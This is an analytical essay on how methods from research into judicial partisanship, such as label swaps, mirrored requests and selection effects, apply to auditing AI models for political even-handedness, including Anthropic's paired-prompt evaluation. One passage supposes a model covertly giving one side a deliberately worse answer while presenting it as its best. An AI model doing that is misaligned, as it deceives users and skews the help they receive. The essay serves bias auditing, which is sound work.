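# Testing AI Systems for Political Even-Handedness with Methods from the Study of Judicial Bias

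## What partiality means for a judge and for an AI system

Political even-handedness, as AI developers use the phrase, means that an AI system treats comparable requests alike, whichever political side they favour. Testing for it is new, but political scientists and legal scholars have spent decades studying whether judges favour a party or an ideology. In both cases, a researcher sees a decision and the reasons given for it, cannot assume those reasons are the real ones, and has to work out from many decisions whether politics influenced them.

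### The courts behind the research

Most of the work here concerns the federal courts of the United States, which have three tiers. Cases usually begin in one of 94 district courts, before a single judge. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, where judges usually sit in panels of three, and can then ask the nine justices of the Supreme Court to take the case. The judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, lists more than 50,000 cases a year for the courts of appeals, while the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100. The courts of appeals have many more cases because they must hear every appeal that comes to them, according to EBSCO's reference article, whereas the justices choose most of theirs. Court staff draw the appeals panels at random, and according to U.S. Courts the judges play no role in the assignments.

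The president appoints federal judges with the Senate's consent. Judges of the courts of appeals serve "during good behavior" (OpenJurist, *Title 28*), which in practice means for life unless Congress removes them. The appointing president's party is a rough political label for each judge, and it predicts votes. *Politics and the Legal System* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2019) traces this line of research to the 1940s and reports on the Supreme Court since 1937. In one study it covers, Republican appointees as a group cast a larger share of conservative votes than Democratic appointees in all 11 subject areas examined. The difference was about 20 percentage points in union, civil rights and due process cases, and 7 to 10 points in areas such as taxation and privacy. The pattern is less consistent on the lower courts, where the appointing party was not an especially good predictor of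 a judge's vote in 5 of 24 areas of law.

### What a developer promises

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. Its developer then trains it further to answer requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a sample week before the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at about 10%. Most people wanted information, but in low-profile contests, including judicial races, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote.

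*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants Claude to behave, says that by default people of every political leaning should see Claude as fair and trustworthy, and "rightly" so. Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where it can, and stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. The word "rightly" matters because each user sees only their own answers, so a model could look fair to nearly everyone and still serve one side worse.

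Their reason for caution is that a model talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Developers also face outside pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI". A developer under such pressure has reasons to appear neutral as well as to be neutral, which is a good argument for measurements that outsiders can check.

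### Position, partiality and disagreement

People use the word "bias" for position, partiality and disagreement, and it helps to separate these before measuring anything. *Position* is where a judge's or model's answers fall relative to others on a political scale. *Partiality* is treating comparable cases or requests differently because of the party or side they favour. *Disagreement* means only that two decision-makers answered the same question differently. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

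Suppose four cases reach a court. In each, a party committee challenges a legal limit on political donations. Researchers code a vote to strike down the limit as conservative and a vote to uphold it as liberal. Cases 1 and 2 concern donations from companies, and cases 3 and 4 concern donations from individuals. The two cases in each pair have the same facts, law and arguments, but Democrats bring one and Republicans bring the other.

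| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: company donations, Democratic challenger | strikes down | upholds | upholds |
| Case 2: company donations, Republican challenger | strikes down | strikes down | upholds |
| Case 3: individual donations, Democratic challenger | strikes down | upholds | upholds |
| Case 4: individual donations, Republican challenger | strikes down | strikes down | upholds |
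| Conservative votes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Republican win rate minus Democratic win rate | 0 points | 100 points | 0 points |

Judge A casts a conservative vote in all four cases but treats Democratic and Republican committees equally, so Judge A is impartial. Judge B casts two conservative votes and two liberal ones, so any scale that counts only the direction of votes will place Judge B in the middle. But Judge B is partial, ruling for the Republicans and against the Democrats every time. Judge C disagrees with Judge A in all four cases and is also impartial.

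Real partiality is rarely this obvious. A judge might favour one party only in close cases. Real dockets also contain few pairs of cases this similar, so Judge B could usually point to some difference between case 1 and case 2, sometimes rightly. A judge might also favour one side of an issue rather than a party, for example by protecting protesters on one side of the abortion debate but not the other. Showing that the two protests were comparable would then take an argument.

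The same distinction applies to language models. A model that gives centrist answers to a political questionnaire is still partial if it writes a polished speech for one party's candidate and a weak one for the other's. Another model might answer well to the left of most voters and yet be impartial in the help it gives both campaigns. Its views could still appear in answers where nobody asked for them, which matters because Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions. The questionnaire score can't settle whether this happens, so it needs a separate test.

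Partiality does not depend on motive. Posner (2008), in *Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?*, separates explicit bias, where a judge knowingly reaches a wrong result to please a constituency, from implicit bias, where judges see the world differently. For example, one judge finds it obvious that the death penalty deters crime, another finds it obvious that it does not, and they rule accordingly. Posner observes that the studies of his day could not distinguish the two kinds of bias. Similarly, a record of a model's answers can show unequal treatment but not its cause.

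### The missing baseline

*Bias and Judging* (Harris and Sen, 2019) notes that social scientists usually think of bias as systematic divergence from some expected value. A bathroom scale is biased if it consistently reads two kilos too high, and anyone can check it with an object of known weight. The known weight is the baseline, or the standard of a correct or neutral answer, but there is mostly no such baseline for judges.

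Christopher Columbus Langdell, a dean of Harvard Law School, held that law is a science and that a trained lawyer can derive the correct judgment from a few principles. If he was right, we could easily identify a biased judge by deriving the correct judgment and comparing it with the judge's ruling. The legal realists, a loose group of scholars and judges who came after him, replied that two judges applying the same law to the same facts often reach different conclusions. Harris and Sen side with the realists. They read the research as showing that applying law to facts gives no clear expected value, so a difference between judges does not prove that either is biased.

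Votes on affirmative action show how much this matters. In figures that Epstein and colleagues cite, Republican appointees voted to uphold affirmative-action plans in less than half of disputes, and Democratic appointees in three out of four. Suppose that the law, properly read, favoured the plan in 75% of those disputes. Then the Republican appointees were the ones out of line. If the proper figure was 45%, it was the Democratic appointees. At 60% both groups leaned, in opposite directions, and at 90% both leaned the same way and one leaned further. The votes are identical in every version. (Even a matching percentage would prove little, since a judge can uphold the right number of plans and pick the wrong ones.)

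Posner reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. He defines political bias as wanting an outcome to the left or right of an impartial one, which the analyst has to stipulate, and he grants that the correct reading of a legal text is often unknowable. He argues that once a study has controlled for other variables, a voting gap between the parties' judges does show that politics influences votes, though it might influence one party's judges, the other's, or both.

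Measuring bias as distance from a reference group assumes that the group itself is unbiased. Harris and Sen report that nearly all the studies in research on race and gender compared women and minority judges with white men, which assumes that white men are unbiased. An AI audit makes the same kind of assumption when it scores every model by its distance from the average voter or from a rival model, and there are several competing definitions of a neutral answer. The problem is smaller for questions that have an agreed answer. People disagree about whether a city should raise its minimum wage, but not about what the minimum wage is now, and a model that treated a true figure and a false one as equally credible would be inaccurate, even if it was more balanced.

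Harris and Sen conclude that scholars should mostly stop asking whether individual judges are biased. Americans worry little about biased members of Congress, they argue, because they expect legislators from different backgrounds to want different things on questions with no single right answer. Harris and Sen would view judges the same way and study the make-up of the judiciary as a whole. This seems right about position and disagreement, but it does not help much with Judge B. A Democratic committee that loses case 1 can support its complaint without a theory of donation law by pointing to Judge B's own ruling in case 2.

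Comparing a decision-maker with itself is attractive because it avoids much of the baseline problem. Harris and Sen's survey includes an example about race rather than party. A 1988 study found that white state trial judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black ones, while black judges treated both alike. A 1990 study found that both groups of judges sentenced black defendants more harshly, so the result was not settled. Even with this method, somebody still has to decide that the two cases are comparable, and the comparison can't be used to tell which of the two rulings was the mistake.

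### When bias does harm

Posner argues that political bias on the bench often does not matter. A legislative majority may want a law that benefits its own voters and burdens everyone else. If judges always defer to the legislature, the law stands. But if some judges belong to the other party, one of them may strike it down, and the majority will have wasted the effort of passing it. To lower that risk, the majority writes a fairer law. Judges with opposite biases also offset one another, so people who plan ahead can expect an unbiased response on average. Posner agrees that impartial judges would be better still, and his argument requires a judiciary with members of both parties, among other conditions.

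The argument does not apply well to a single language model. It relies on having many judges with opposed leanings and assigning cases to them at random. A model with millions of users is closer to one judge who hears every case, whose lean does not average out. Several models with opposed leanings might offset each other across a population, but people pick their own chatbot, and a user who gets a slanted answer gains nothing from the opposite slant in a stranger's conversation. So there is more reason to care about partiality in one widely used model than in one of the many judges on the courts of appeals.

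### From courts to models, and where the match is loose

To borrow the judicial methods, an auditor has to decide what stands in for what.

| In a court | In an AI audit | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Model | Instructions from a business customer can change how the model behaves |
| Case | Prompt (the text a user sends) | A tester can write the prompt and repeat it word for word |
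| Docket | Prompt set | Litigants and courts shape a docket, while the auditor picks the prompts |
| Vote | Answer | An answer need not favour either side |
| Panel | Group of models | Judges on a panel confer, while models answer separately unless someone connects them |

Some differences between judges and AI systems make AI systems easier to test for partiality. It takes a researcher only seconds to give a model the same case twice with the parties' names exchanged, which no researcher can do with a judge.

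The row for votes is the troublesome one because a judge has to rule for one side, whereas a model can decline, lay out both positions, or write whatever each side asks for. Anthropic's stated defaults encourage the last two. If a model writes equally strong speeches for a Democrat and a Republican, coding them as votes would count as siding with both parties. That makes no sense for a judge, but it is what the developer wants from the model. A model that refuses both requests is equally impartial but much less useful, and Askell and colleagues insist that unhelpfulness has real downsides.

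A model's partiality will often show in the amount and quality of help it gives each side. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives the example of a model that defends one position at length and offers a single sentence for the opposing one. Refusals need the same attention. Under the constitution, Claude may decline a task, but it should be open about declining and should not present a deliberately worse answer as its best. A deliberately worse answer is harder to catch than an open refusal because the user has nothing to compare it with.

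Unlike a judge's vote, which commits the judge to an outcome, a persuasive essay written at a user's request does not commit the model to any position. Askell and colleagues class such writing as performative, meaning that both sides know it does not state the writer's own view. These essays are useful for testing partiality, but they should not be read as evidence of the model's position. Answers that do resemble a verdict are uncommon in ordinary use. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's usage data from April and May 2026, found that nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. An audit that only asks a model to pick a side therefore tests a small part of what people use it for.

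Finally, the same model can behave differently in different products. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice. A one-sided answer in that app follows an instruction and is weak evidence of the model's defaults, so an auditor has to record the instructions along with the answer.

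## Changing the party and holding the case fixed

Judge B's partiality was easy to see because cases 1 and 2 differed only in the party that brought them. The most direct test of partiality tries to create such pairs on purpose. The tester changes who benefits, holds the merits fixed and compares the outcomes.

Some notation shows where this can go wrong. Let m stand for the merits of a case, meaning everything that ought to affect the decision. Let Y(m, R) be the outcome when a case with those merits would benefit Republicans, and Y(m, D) the outcome when it would benefit Democrats. Partiality in that case is then

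Y(m, R) − Y(m, D)

A *label swap* measures this difference directly. The tester changes only the named party or speaker. For example, the tester might ask a model to grade the same speech twice, once as the work of a Democratic senator and once as the work of a Republican. The speech's merits are the same both times, so any gap in the grades is suspect.

A *mirrored request* is a pair of prompts that ask for the same kind of help with opposite political claims, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. Here the merits can change along with the side. If the Republican version has merits m₁ and the Democratic version has merits m₂, the tester observes

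Y(m₁, R) − Y(m₂, D) = [Y(m₁, R) − Y(m₁, D)] + [Y(m₁, D) − Y(m₂, D)]

The first bracket is partiality. The second is the difference due to the merits alone, which an impartial model would also show. Suppose ten good studies support one side's claim and two support the other's. An honest model will write a better-sourced essay for the first claim, and a tester who compares the essays may mistake this for bias. The tester can also make the opposite mistake, because a model that pads out the weaker case will look even-handed.

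Testers still need mirrored requests, because much of what people ask of a model has no label to swap. Changing a name does not turn an argument for gun control into an argument against it. A label swap is a clean test only if the label has no bearing on the task, as when the model checks a speech for logical errors. A model that has to predict a senator's next vote, by contrast, should use the senator's party. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so if it gives a speech 7 out of 10 under one label and 6 under the other, the tester needs to know how often two runs with the same label differ by a point.

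People often fail label swaps. *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (Epstein, Parker and Segal, 2018) describes a 2012 experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed all their subjects the same video of a demonstration. They told half the subjects that it was an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic and the other half that it was a gay-rights protest outside a military recruitment centre. Liberals saw the abortion protest as violent and the gay-rights protest as peaceful, and conservatives saw the reverse. The paper also cites a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen that changed the source of a policy proposal. Liberals were more willing to accept limits on welfare when the proposal came from their own side.

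### Whose speech the justices protect

Researchers cannot show the Supreme Court the same case twice, so Epstein, Parker and Segal looked for the same pattern in its record. They collected all 530 free-expression cases that the Court decided after argument between its 1953 and 2014 terms, with 4,644 votes by 33 justices. For each vote, they recorded whether the justice sided with the person claiming a right to speak. They also coded the speech as liberal or conservative. For example, antiwar protest, pro-union speech and association with communist groups counted as liberal, while commercial advertising and anti-abortion protest counted as conservative.

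Political scientists had long assumed that liberal justices favour free speech and conservative justices favour regulating it. If that were the whole story, the content of the speech would not matter. The raw percentages of votes for the speaker look different:

| Justices | Liberal speech | Conservative speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 37.6% | 57.1% | 19.5 points towards conservative speech |
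| Moderate | 37.7% | 54.7% | 17.0 points towards conservative speech |
| Liberal | 76.3% | 54.7% | 21.6 points towards liberal speech |

Liberal justices were far more protective of liberal speech than conservative justices were. When the speech was conservative, the two groups differed little, and conservative justices supported the speaker slightly more often.

We can conclude that each camp favours its own side by about 20 points only if we assume that liberal and conservative speakers had equally good cases. Suppose instead that the moderates were impartial, and that conservative speakers won more of their votes because they had better cases. The merits would then account for a 17-point advantage for conservative speakers in every group's votes. Measured against that advantage, the conservative justices favoured their own side by only 2.5 points, and the liberal justices favoured theirs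 by 38.6. If the liberal justices were the impartial group instead, the conservative justices' bias would be 41.1 points.

The sum is 41.1 points in every version. Comparing how two groups of justices respond to the same change in the speech cancels out any advantage in merits that both groups face. So the comparison can show that the side of the speech affects votes, but not how to divide the effect between the camps, which is the missing-baseline problem again. (Even this is a little too neat, because the table pools 60 years and the groups did not hear exactly the same cases.)

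To deal with differences between cases, Epstein and colleagues fitted a statistical model with controls. These include the direction of the law under challenge, the lower court's ruling, the form of the speech and the chief justice of the time. Each justice has an ideology score from 0, the most conservative, to 1, the most liberal. In their estimates, going from conservative to liberal speech changes the log-odds of a vote for the speaker by

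−1.85 + 4.40 × ideology

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a vote for the speaker to the probability of a vote against. The shift in log-odds is −1.85 for a justice at the conservative end and +2.55 for one at the liberal end. Where the law under challenge leaned liberal, the predicted chance of a vote for the speaker fell from 45% to 12% for the most conservative justices and rose from 52% to 92% for the most liberal. The difference between the two shifts is 4.40, with a 95% interval from 3.41 to 5.40, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern.

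The formula predicts no lean at a score of about 0.42, which falls among the moderates. Yet in the raw votes the moderates leaned towards conservative speech by 17 points. The controls may explain some of this difference, but the formula also assumes that ideology has a straight-line effect, while in the table the moderates vote almost exactly like the conservatives. The estimate that both ends of the ideological scale lean by similar amounts therefore depends partly on that assumption.

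A more basic objection is that real cases always differ in more than their politics. A justice might sincerely believe that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers advertising more fully than obscenity. That justice would vote the same way whoever was speaking, but would still look partial in these data. Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers thought to code.

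The legal scholar Todd Pettys challenged several of the coding choices in an earlier draft. In one case, a prisoner complained that his membership in a white supremacist group had been used against him. Pettys would have coded this as liberal because the speaker was a prisoner, whereas the authors coded it as conservative because of the message. They then recoded the whole data set by speaker and got almost the same results. They also got consistent results from the 251 cases that raised no legal issue except free expression. But in the most recent period alone, under Chief Justice John Roberts, the key estimate was no longer statistically significant. This may just be because the sample was small, with only 373 votes from 42 cases.

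These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of coding. They do less to answer the objection about the advertising justice, because it concerns what the justices believe about the law, and recoding the speaker does not measure those beliefs. The study is good evidence that votes depend on the political side of the speech, but weaker evidence that the justices would treat two cases differently if that were the only difference between them.

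### Election disputes

Election law comes closer to a label swap. Kang and Shepherd, in *The Long Shadow of Bush v. Gore* (2016), point out that state courts regularly decide disputes over election rules that determine who wins, as the case in their title did for the 2000 presidential election. A dispute over whether to count defective ballots has a less fixed ideological direction than a dispute over obscenity. Whatever their party, candidates who are behind usually want the ballots counted and candidates who are ahead usually do not. A judge with a consistent view of election law should therefore help Democrats in some years and Republicans in others. If judges keep ruling for their own party, their legal philosophy is a less likely explanation.

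Kang and Shepherd did find party loyalty, and elected and appointed judges behaved similarly. Among elected Republican judges, loyalty rose with the campaign money they received from their party. *Partisan Justice*, a summary by the American Constitution Society, which supported the research, adds that money's influence largely disappeared among judges who would not face another election. It also disappeared in the more visible election cases.

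The merits of a ballot dispute do not depend on who paid for the judge's last campaign. If one party simply brought better cases, there would be no obvious reason for its advantage to grow with contributions. The money effect also mostly fades in a judge's final term. If parties were just giving money to judges who were already loyal, those judges should stay loyal in that term too. This is not conclusive, because judges who are about to retire may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern with money is better evidence of partiality than a gap in votes alone.

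Epstein and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Randall Lloyd that found a similar pattern in redistricting cases. Judges were more likely to uphold electoral maps drawn by their own party's legislators, even after Lloyd controlled for the judges' ideology. That control separates party loyalty from position on a left–right scale, which is not possible with the free-speech data.

### One appeal, two defendants

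An experimenter can hold the merits fixed by writing the case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber had convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes, and the judges had to affirm or reverse the conviction and explain why briefly in writing. They worked from legal briefs, agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision.

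The two-by-two experiment randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants and one of two precedents, which pointed in opposite directions. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) describes one defendant as a regretful, conciliatory Croat and the other as a hateful, nationalist Serb. Neither man's character was legally relevant to whether he had committed the crime. In the notation above, m is the same for both defendants, so any difference between their affirmance rates beyond chance comes from swapping the defendants.

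The precedent had no detectable effect, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by about 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The difference was statistically significant, but with 31 judges taking part, it amounts to about seven judges in a group of fifteen or sixteen. The experiment is therefore good evidence of an effect, but not of its exact size. Each judge also saw only one defendant, so the result describes judges as a group and cannot show whether any particular judge was partial. A tester can avoid this limit by giving both versions to the same language model.

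The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. They discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on the outcome, and other legal and policy considerations. Nobody could have found the bias by reading one of these opinions. Testers who look for partiality in a model's explanation of its answer face the same difficulty, which is a strong reason to compare the model's answers before and after swapping the party.

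Spamann and colleagues later extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries and added a third precedent with exactly the same facts as the appeal. They could barely detect an effect of precedent and estimated it to be smaller than that of the defendant's character. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found no effect of sympathy. Perhaps a hateful nationalist accused of war crimes provokes a reaction that a party to a traffic accident does not. So it would be wrong to generalize the 45 points to all judging.

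Sympathy is also different from politics, whose effect *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* came closer to testing. Its 253 sitting judges were as divided as the general public on matters such as climate change and marijuana, but their cultural outlook did not influence their answers to problems of legal reasoning. The same was true of practising lawyers, while law students were nearly as biased as the public.

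These results are hard to reconcile with a single trait called "bias". *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports giving the same war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant, whereas the judges had done the opposite. Law students therefore resisted sympathy in one experiment but were swayed by political outlook in another, and judges showed the reverse pattern. The tasks and samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a test of sympathy can be misleading about political bias.

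### The same appeal with a language model

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the same two defendants and the same two kinds of precedent. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. In this respect, GPT-4o resembled the law students rather than the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, reports that they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and also explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Neither worked. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

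In 2026 they published a second comparison, *Silicon Formalism*, based on Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case. Participants had to decide which state's law governed the accident, some by applying a firm rule and others by applying a standard that left room for discretion. GPT-5 followed the law in every case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, confirms that the AI models were completely consistent while the human judges were not. The judges followed the law in only about half of cases, which is what one would expect if the law made little difference to them. Chance decided which outcome the law supported, so a judge who ignored it would still agree with it about half the time.

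It is doubtful that this makes GPT-5 the better judge, and Posner himself is sceptical. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but a loose legal standard may permit the departure. In the lecture, Posner observed that law students are also rigid about rules and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

These results are limited evidence about political even-handedness, partly because neither experiment changed a political party. GPT-4o's decisions did not depend on a Croat defendant's remorse, which shows that the model can set aside one irrelevant feature when it has a legal rule to follow. Any law textbook would describe the defendant's character as irrelevant to guilt, and a model trained on a great deal of legal writing could easily have learned this. A voter who asks for help comparing two candidates supplies no such rule. The model has to choose which facts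 to mention and how warmly to describe each candidate, and any of those choices could introduce a political lean.

GPT-4o responded to sympathy and precedent as the law students did, but law students were far from neutral when researchers tested their political outlook directly. A decision-maker can therefore be unmoved by sympathy and still favor one party over another. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o shares the students' politics.

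A better test would keep the appeal and replace the defendants with a Democratic official and a Republican official accused of the same offence. The tester would run each version many times and include some cases where the law is unclear, because a clear precedent may lead even a biased model to rule the same way for both parties. Researchers have tried a version of this by attaching different parties' names to the same parliamentary motion, and those results belong with the work that places models on political scales.

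### Anthropic's paired prompts

The best-documented test from an AI developer uses mirrored requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes this automated evaluation, and the company has published the prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

Anthropic chose 150 contested topics, mostly from US politics, and wrote pairs of prompts that approach each topic from opposite sides. One pair, for example, is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The prompts cover nine types of task, including writing a persuasive essay, writing a funny story, describing the research that supports a claim, and saying whether the model would back a policy. There are 1,350 pairs in total, equal to 150 topics times nine task types.

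Each model answered both prompts in a pair, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures. For *even-handedness*, the main measure, the grader compares how fully the two answers engage with their requests, how deep their analysis goes and how strong their evidence is. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. *Opposing perspectives* records whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats. *Refusals* records whether the model declined to help. Anthropic then averaged the results over all pairs, weighted equally.

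The even-handedness scores below are from November 2025, and the developers have since replaced these models. The third column shows how many of the 1,350 pairs would be uneven if each score were the share of even pairs.

| Model | Even-handedness | Uneven pairs (approx.) | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 40 | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 54 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 68 | Yes |
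| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 81 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 149 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 459 | Yes |

The last column matters because a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, can noticeably change the result. Claude's system prompt included instructions on political even-handedness. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, so GPT-5 might have done better in its usual setting, although Gemini still came first. Anthropic treats the top four as similar, which seems right because the gaps between them are small, scores can shift from one run to the next, and AI graders do not always agree about the same pair. The gap between those four and Llama 4 is too large to be explained by such variation.

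The even-handedness score, however, doesn't show which side a model favours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score 94% whether its 81 uneven pairs were split about equally between left and right or all favoured the same side. In the first case it would be somewhat erratic but not systematically partial, while in the second it would favour one side in 6% of pairs. A court researcher would report which party gains from a judge's unequal treatment as well as how often it occurs, because readers most want to know who gains. An auditor can easily fix this by having the grader record which answer was better, then reporting left-favouring and right-favouring pairs separately.

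The other two measures, acknowledgment of opposing views and refusals, also need to be split by side. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. But an average of 46% could mean 46% for each side, or 80% for conservative users and 12% for liberal users. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, against 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. These refusal rates are evidence of partiality only if a model refuses one side more often than the other.

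A high rate of opposing perspectives is not always good either, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it. Whether an essay should contain caveats is a question about helpfulness. A model can be impartial with many caveats or none, as long as it treats both sides the same way.

The second bracket in the equation causes the most trouble for tasks that involve evidence. Funny stories about each party's supporters don't depend on evidence, so a large gap in quality between them is hard to justify. But when the task is to cite research supporting a claim from each side, one claim may have more research behind it. The grader still looks for similarly strong evidence in both answers, so a model could lose points for being accurate or gain them by making weak research sound strong.

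The 94% and 97% scores are still informative. A model that wrote well for one party and badly for the other across most tasks could not score that high, and Llama 4, which is widely available, scored well below that. But each score averages tasks where the two sides should come out equal with tasks where perhaps they should not. Reporting the task types separately would help, as would fact-checking both answers whenever the prompts make factual claims.

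Label swaps could cover part of the remaining gap. An auditor could take an essay that a model has already written, attribute it to a Democratic group in one prompt and a Republican group in another, and ask the model each time to rate the quality of its evidence. The essay would be identical, so this would isolate the first bracket. It would not show whether the model writes worse essays for one side, so the auditor also needs the mirrored requests.

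Anthropic also notes that the evaluation covers only single answers to short prompts and weights all topics equally, regardless of how often people ask about them. It would therefore miss a lean that develops over a long conversation, and a model could score well while still being uneven on the few topics that dominate its political conversations.

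## Which cases and which prompts get observed

Label swaps and mirrored requests show how a model treats two sides on the prompts a tester chose to write, but the results may not hold for other prompts. Researchers who study courts face the same problem. They see only the disputes that someone took to court and the parties did not settle and, at the Supreme Court, only those the justices agreed to hear. If the missing cases differ from the ones on record, judges can look more or less biased than they are. Researchers call this distortion a selection effect.

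### Why close cases reach a judge

George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic account in a 1984 article, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. A trial costs more than a settlement, so two parties who agree about what the judge will do have good reason to settle and share the savings. They go to trial when the plaintiff, who brings the case, is much more optimistic about it than the defendant. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), write the condition as

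P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost $30,000 more than a settlement, the parties go to trial only when their estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

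Such a large difference is likely only in close cases. Each side judges the strength of the case with some error. Suppose the plaintiff places the case at the point where the judge's ruling would flip, and the defendant places it one standard deviation (the typical size of the error) lower. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%. They are 34 points apart, so they go to trial. Suppose instead that the case is much weaker, and the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below that point and the defendant three. They disagree about the strength of the case as much as before, but the plaintiff now sees about a 2% chance of winning and the defendant about 0.1%. Both expect the defendant to win, so they settle.

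This is a problem for comparing judges by how often plaintiffs win. Suppose every dispute is scored from 0 to 100 by the strength of the plaintiff's case, with scores spread evenly. There are two new judges. Judge A rules for plaintiffs above 40, and Judge B rules for them above 60. The lawyers know this, and only cases within 10 points of the judge's threshold are litigated.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
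|---|---|---|
| Rules for the plaintiff above | 40 | 60 |
| Litigated cases | 30 to 50 | 50 to 70 |
| Litigated cases the plaintiff wins | 40 to 50 | 60 to 70 |
| Plaintiff win rate, litigated cases | 50% | 50% |
| Plaintiff win rate if the judge decided every case | 60% | 40% |

Judge A is much friendlier to plaintiffs, but this doesn't show in the litigated cases because plaintiffs take weaker cases to trial before Judge A.

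The same arithmetic can hide partiality. Suppose a single judge uses a threshold of 40 for Republican plaintiffs and 60 for Democratic ones. Both groups win half of their litigated cases, so comparing their win rates would not reveal the bias. A Democratic plaintiff with a case of strength 45 would have won as a Republican but has to settle for very little, and that settlement never enters the data. Random assignment would give judges similar disputes to begin with, but litigants could still settle once they knew who their judge was.

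### How much can still be inferred

Priest and Klein concluded that we can learn nothing about the law or the judge from win rates. They wrote that the parties themselves would act to "neutralize judicial bias" (quoted in *The Intersection of Judicial Attitudes and Litigant Selection Theories*, Yates and Coggins, 2009). Yates and Coggins point out that this fits badly with the view, common among political scientists, that justices' policy preferences drive their decisions.

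Klerman and Lee reply that the exact 50% result holds only in the limit, as the parties' predictions become perfect, and in that limit there would be no trials to study. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to this limit, because only about 1% of cases went to trial and they assumed the other 99% had settled. But judges end many cases without a trial, by ruling on motions. A better estimate is that about two-thirds of American cases settle, and outside the United States the figure is often 20% or lower.

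Suppose we change the example so that each judge has 600 disputes and the parties litigate all the close cases and one in six of the others. Two-thirds of the disputes then settle, as in Klerman and Lee's estimate. Plaintiffs win 110 of 200 decided cases before Judge A (55%) and 90 of 200 before Judge B (45%). Selection has halved the true difference of 20 points, but Judge A still appears friendlier to plaintiffs. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues more generally that selection effects are partial, so win rates can still be informative.

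Some direct evidence suggests that selection does not hide all differences between cases or judges. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected recessions to bring weaker employment discrimination suits, because people who cannot find new work are more likely to sue. If selection had fully hidden this change, the win rate at trial would have stayed the same, but it fell. Klerman and Lee also cite the many studies in which the appointing president predicts a judge's decisions, which should not happen if litigants fully cancelled out judicial bias.

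Selection does not always favour close cases either. In a study of medical malpractice claims, experts reviewed the files of settled and litigated disputes. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that did not. One explanation is that doctors know more than patients about what went wrong, so they settle when they are likely to lose. Plaintiffs then win less often at trial than they would if every claim were tried. Private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England showed the opposite pattern. Juries found guilt in 82% of litigated cases and 37% of settled ones.

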